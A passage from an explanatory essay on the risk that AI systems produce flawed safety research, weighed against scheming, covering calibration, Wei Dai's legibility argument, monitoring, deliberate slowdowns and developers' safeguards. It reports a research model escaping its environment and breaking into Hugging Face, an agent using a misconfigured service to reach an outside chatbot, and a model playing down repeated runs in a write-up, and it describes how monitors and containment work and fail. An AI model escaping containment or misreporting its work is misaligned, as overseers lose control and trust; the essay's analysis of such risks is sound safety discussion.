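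Demski suggests looking for the causes of such errors and borrowing ideas from logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved. The theory comes with formal guarantees about the reasoning, which current models lack. Demski presents all of this as conjecture.

Better reasoning could also make AI more dangerous. One commenter on the post thinks the chief obstacle to a dangerous superintelligence is getting AI to understand complicated subjects correctly, which is almost exactly what Demski wants to improve. On this view, for each day sooner that the work makes AI useful for safety, the danger also arrives a day sooner. Another participant hoped for a better ratio, perhaps three days gained on safety for each day the danger moves closer.

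Suppose that without the work, AI that can help with safety would arrive in 24 months and dangerous AI in 30, leaving six months to use the help. If the work brings the helpful AI forward by three months and the dangerous AI forward by one, the gap grows to eight months. If it brings both forward by one month, the gap stays at six and people have a month less to prepare.

Demski accepts that the work would probably speed up capabilities, but doesn't think the gap is all that matters. A model that generalises badly can be excellent at everything people test but fail abruptly just beyond it, so people may not notice when they start relying on it for too much. Since developers are racing anyway, Demski would rather they used AI that is better at noticing its own blind spots. This assumes they would listen to it, and Demski concedes that if the leading companies don't care whether their own AI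 thinks it is safe to proceed, sharing almost any insight about capabilities with them is a bad idea.

### Getting models to report doubt

A narrower aim is to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy. For example, a calibrated model's answers are right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. Developers can train for this on questions with known answers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes related work on the company's most capable models, including training them to be more honest about their actions, capabilities and limitations.

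Progress may be slow, since Anthropic's automated researchers closed only 39% of the gap on concealed uncertainty. Calibration can also look good overall but be poor where it matters. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 claims. It gets 855 of the 900 routine claims right, but only 45 of the 100 fuzzy ones. Overall, 90% of its claims are correct, so it looks perfectly calibrated even though more than half of its fuzzy claims are wrong. A developer could discover this by scoring the fuzzy claims separately, but only if somebody knew the right answers. Calibration training also offers little protection against a scheming model, which can state whatever confidence suits its plan.

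Better methods for judging fuzzy work would help more, if researchers can find them. Google DeepMind's experiments with debate training are one attempt. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have proposed condensing large bodies of research into a few studies that people can examine. Success on questions with known answers may not carry over to the questions that matter, as with Carlsmith's proposed experiments.

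Methods for reliably scoring fuzzy work also have uses outside safety. A developer could use them to train AI to plan a company's strategy or to choose promising experiments in capabilities research, so companies have a reason to pay for general methods themselves. Public money would probably make more difference on problems specific to safety assessments, such as how to combine many studies whose errors may share a cause.

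### Solving only the problems that people can see

Safety research can backfire even if it succeeds, according to Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and expects them to delay deploying an AI while they know such a problem is unsolved. But they may well deploy it while an obscure, "illegible" problem remains. Solving a legible problem can therefore bring deployment forward and leave less time to solve the illegible ones.

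Suppose a developer won't deploy its next system until researchers have solved a visible problem, which will take four years, or two with extra funding. Researchers also have a 20% chance each year of solving a hidden problem. The chance that they have solved it is 59% after four years (1 − 0.8^4) and 36% after two. The extra funding therefore lowers the chance that the system is free of both problems when it is deployed.

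The result reverses if the developer will deploy after two years whatever happens. The extra funding then raises the chance that the system has neither problem from zero to 36%, because the visible problem is certain to remain without it.

The argument depends on whether visible problems delay deployment. One commenter was sceptical, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied to objections like this that the argument still applies to whichever problems do delay deployment.

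OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 gives Dai some support. In July, one of its research models escaped its closed environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Because of this incident and early evidence of the next model's hacking ability, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. But two weeks is very little time to solve a hidden problem.

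Scheming is probably more visible than flawed research, since a model that breaks out or plots against its developer causes alarm as soon as somebody catches it, while a flawed study causes none until somebody finds the flaw. Dai's argument therefore seems to favour work on flawed research. But if leaders came to see slop as the main obstacle, a fix that raised benchmark scores could also speed up deployment without removing the errors the benchmarks missed.

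Dai advises making hidden problems visible, which is almost as good as solving them. Epoch AI's comparison of two models' research write-ups with their transcripts is a good example, because it showed how a respectable report could conceal a failed project. Dai thinks that once a problem is widely understood, people should consider moving on to more obscure ones.

Paul Christiano objects, in Dai's summary, that people sometimes have to solve a visible problem first to gain the knowledge and skills they need for a hidden one. For instance, they might need to learn to align current models before they can align much stronger ones. Another commenter added that problems become visible gradually, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem is a good way to explain it. These are strong reasons not to abandon visible problems altogether.

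### Human work on the hardest questions

In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a follow-up list of neglected problems, Dai says that AI needs philosophical competence to help with safety research and that few people recognise this. A model could be excellent at mathematics and programming but still bad at noticing what a safety argument leaves out. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether AI's wisdom will inevitably fall dangerously far behind its technical ability.

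If that happens, people will have to do more of the conceptual work themselves, as Wentworth's team is trying to do. Even a partial theory would help them find the faults in an AI's research.

The work is slow, though, and people can't speed it up a hundredfold by running copies of themselves. It is also hard to tell which conceptual questions are worth the effort. A commenter on Dai's original post suspected that many of the neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and that most of the philosophical ones could wait until people have built very capable AI, as long as that AI lets people correct it. Waiting might work for questions about ethics, but not for the question of how to tell whether an AI really will accept correction, because people need that answer before they rely on the AI.

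### Continuing to look for schemers

Part of the case for keeping scheming as a priority is that developers know some ways to address it. They can watch a model's actions, restrict its access and test both measures with simulated attacks. If this work reliably reduces the risk, it may deserve funding even from someone who agrees with Wentworth that most of the danger lies elsewhere.

OpenAI's new monitoring system is expensive to run. The company estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the models it covers. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that models produce. They pass possible problems to slower AI investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

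Some of these tools could also catch flawed research. An AI monitor that compared each write-up with its transcript might have flagged the repeated runs that Claude Fable 5 played down in Epoch AI's test. Such a monitor would reduce both dangers, but only while models reason in text it can follow. It would also miss errors the model itself had not detected, so Wentworth's objection to control research still applies.

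### Slowing down to check the work

More time could reduce both dangers. If AI systems produce 1,000 results a month and people can examine only 200 of them closely, the other 800 go unchecked. If development ran at a fifth of the speed, people could examine them all. Extra time helps less if the reviewers share the mistaken assumption behind a result, although a longer delay gives others a chance to challenge it.

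A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. OpenAI has made this argument for shared rules, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). On 30 November the company called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before crossing a limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit or the evidence needed to cross it.

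OpenAI has also committed to slowing or stopping work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It still plans to automate alignment research under human supervision.

Flawed research is a problem for any rule that has developers stop when the evidence for safety falls short, because it can supply evidence that seems good enough. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* suggests that research on safety and alignment could help people decide whether the whole field should slow down. If AI systems do that research badly, people could wrongly conclude that they don't need to slow down, and lose the extra time in which they might have found the mistakes.

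Unconditional delays avoid this problem. A developer could promise to wait six months between model generations, no matter how reassuring the results were. But it would have to wait even when the research was sound, and competitors would have to accept the same delay.

### What developers do now

OpenAI's published safeguards deal mainly with what a model might do, and only indirectly with whether its research is correct. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI's fullest statement of them, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model.

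The company uses four layers of protection: alignment, restrictions on what the model can reach, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research it relies mostly on restrictions and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. This gives some protection against honest error. If a study wrongly concludes that a training method worked, the resulting model is still in a closed environment and monitored by other systems.

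That protection weakens when employees start using the model for their work. The model can then reach the internet and OpenAI's internal messages and source code, so the company has to rely more on alignment. Before this step, OpenAI tests how well the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions, while others replay records of past programming work. A mistake in the design of these tests could do a lot of damage, because a model that does well on them is given much more freedom.

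Ordinary mistakes can undermine containment too. On 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A new central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

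Having several layers helped, since monitoring caught what containment had missed. But OpenAI now uses teams of its strongest models to test containment, and expects models to do most of its security work soon. If those models share a blind spot with the model they are guarding against, several layers could fail for the same reason.

Safety cases would be a natural place to address this, because an honest mistake in the evidence can invalidate one just as a lie can. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

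OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. It also acknowledges that these measurements have limits, and discusses whether test results hold outside the test and whether models know they are being tested. An honest researcher could easily misjudge whether results generalise, so that question matters even if no model is trying to deceive anyone.

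Other formal commitments focus more narrowly on a model's aims or misconduct. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends to some internal uses of a model, but only for risks that come from circumventing human oversight, which leaves out a model that sincerely misjudges a safety question. Anthropic's policy has a similar limit, at least as quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison of three companies. The policy calls for a case that identifies the most pressing risks from models "pursuing misaligned goals" and explains how the company has reduced them. An AI researcher with no such goals could still produce faulty evidence for that case.

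Under Google DeepMind's plan, as quoted in the same comparison, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. These reviewers can question the evidence, but whether they find an honest error depends on how well they understand the research and how much time they have.

Anthropic's researchers take honest error more seriously than the wording of its policy suggests, since they expect that people will have to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results. Developers could build the same caution into their formal reviews by having reviewers ask which results in a safety case came from AI, who checked them without relying on a closely related model, and what assumptions the results all share. In the earlier example, the last question might have led reviewers to the tests' single-session limit, if any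 of them had recognised it as an assumption.
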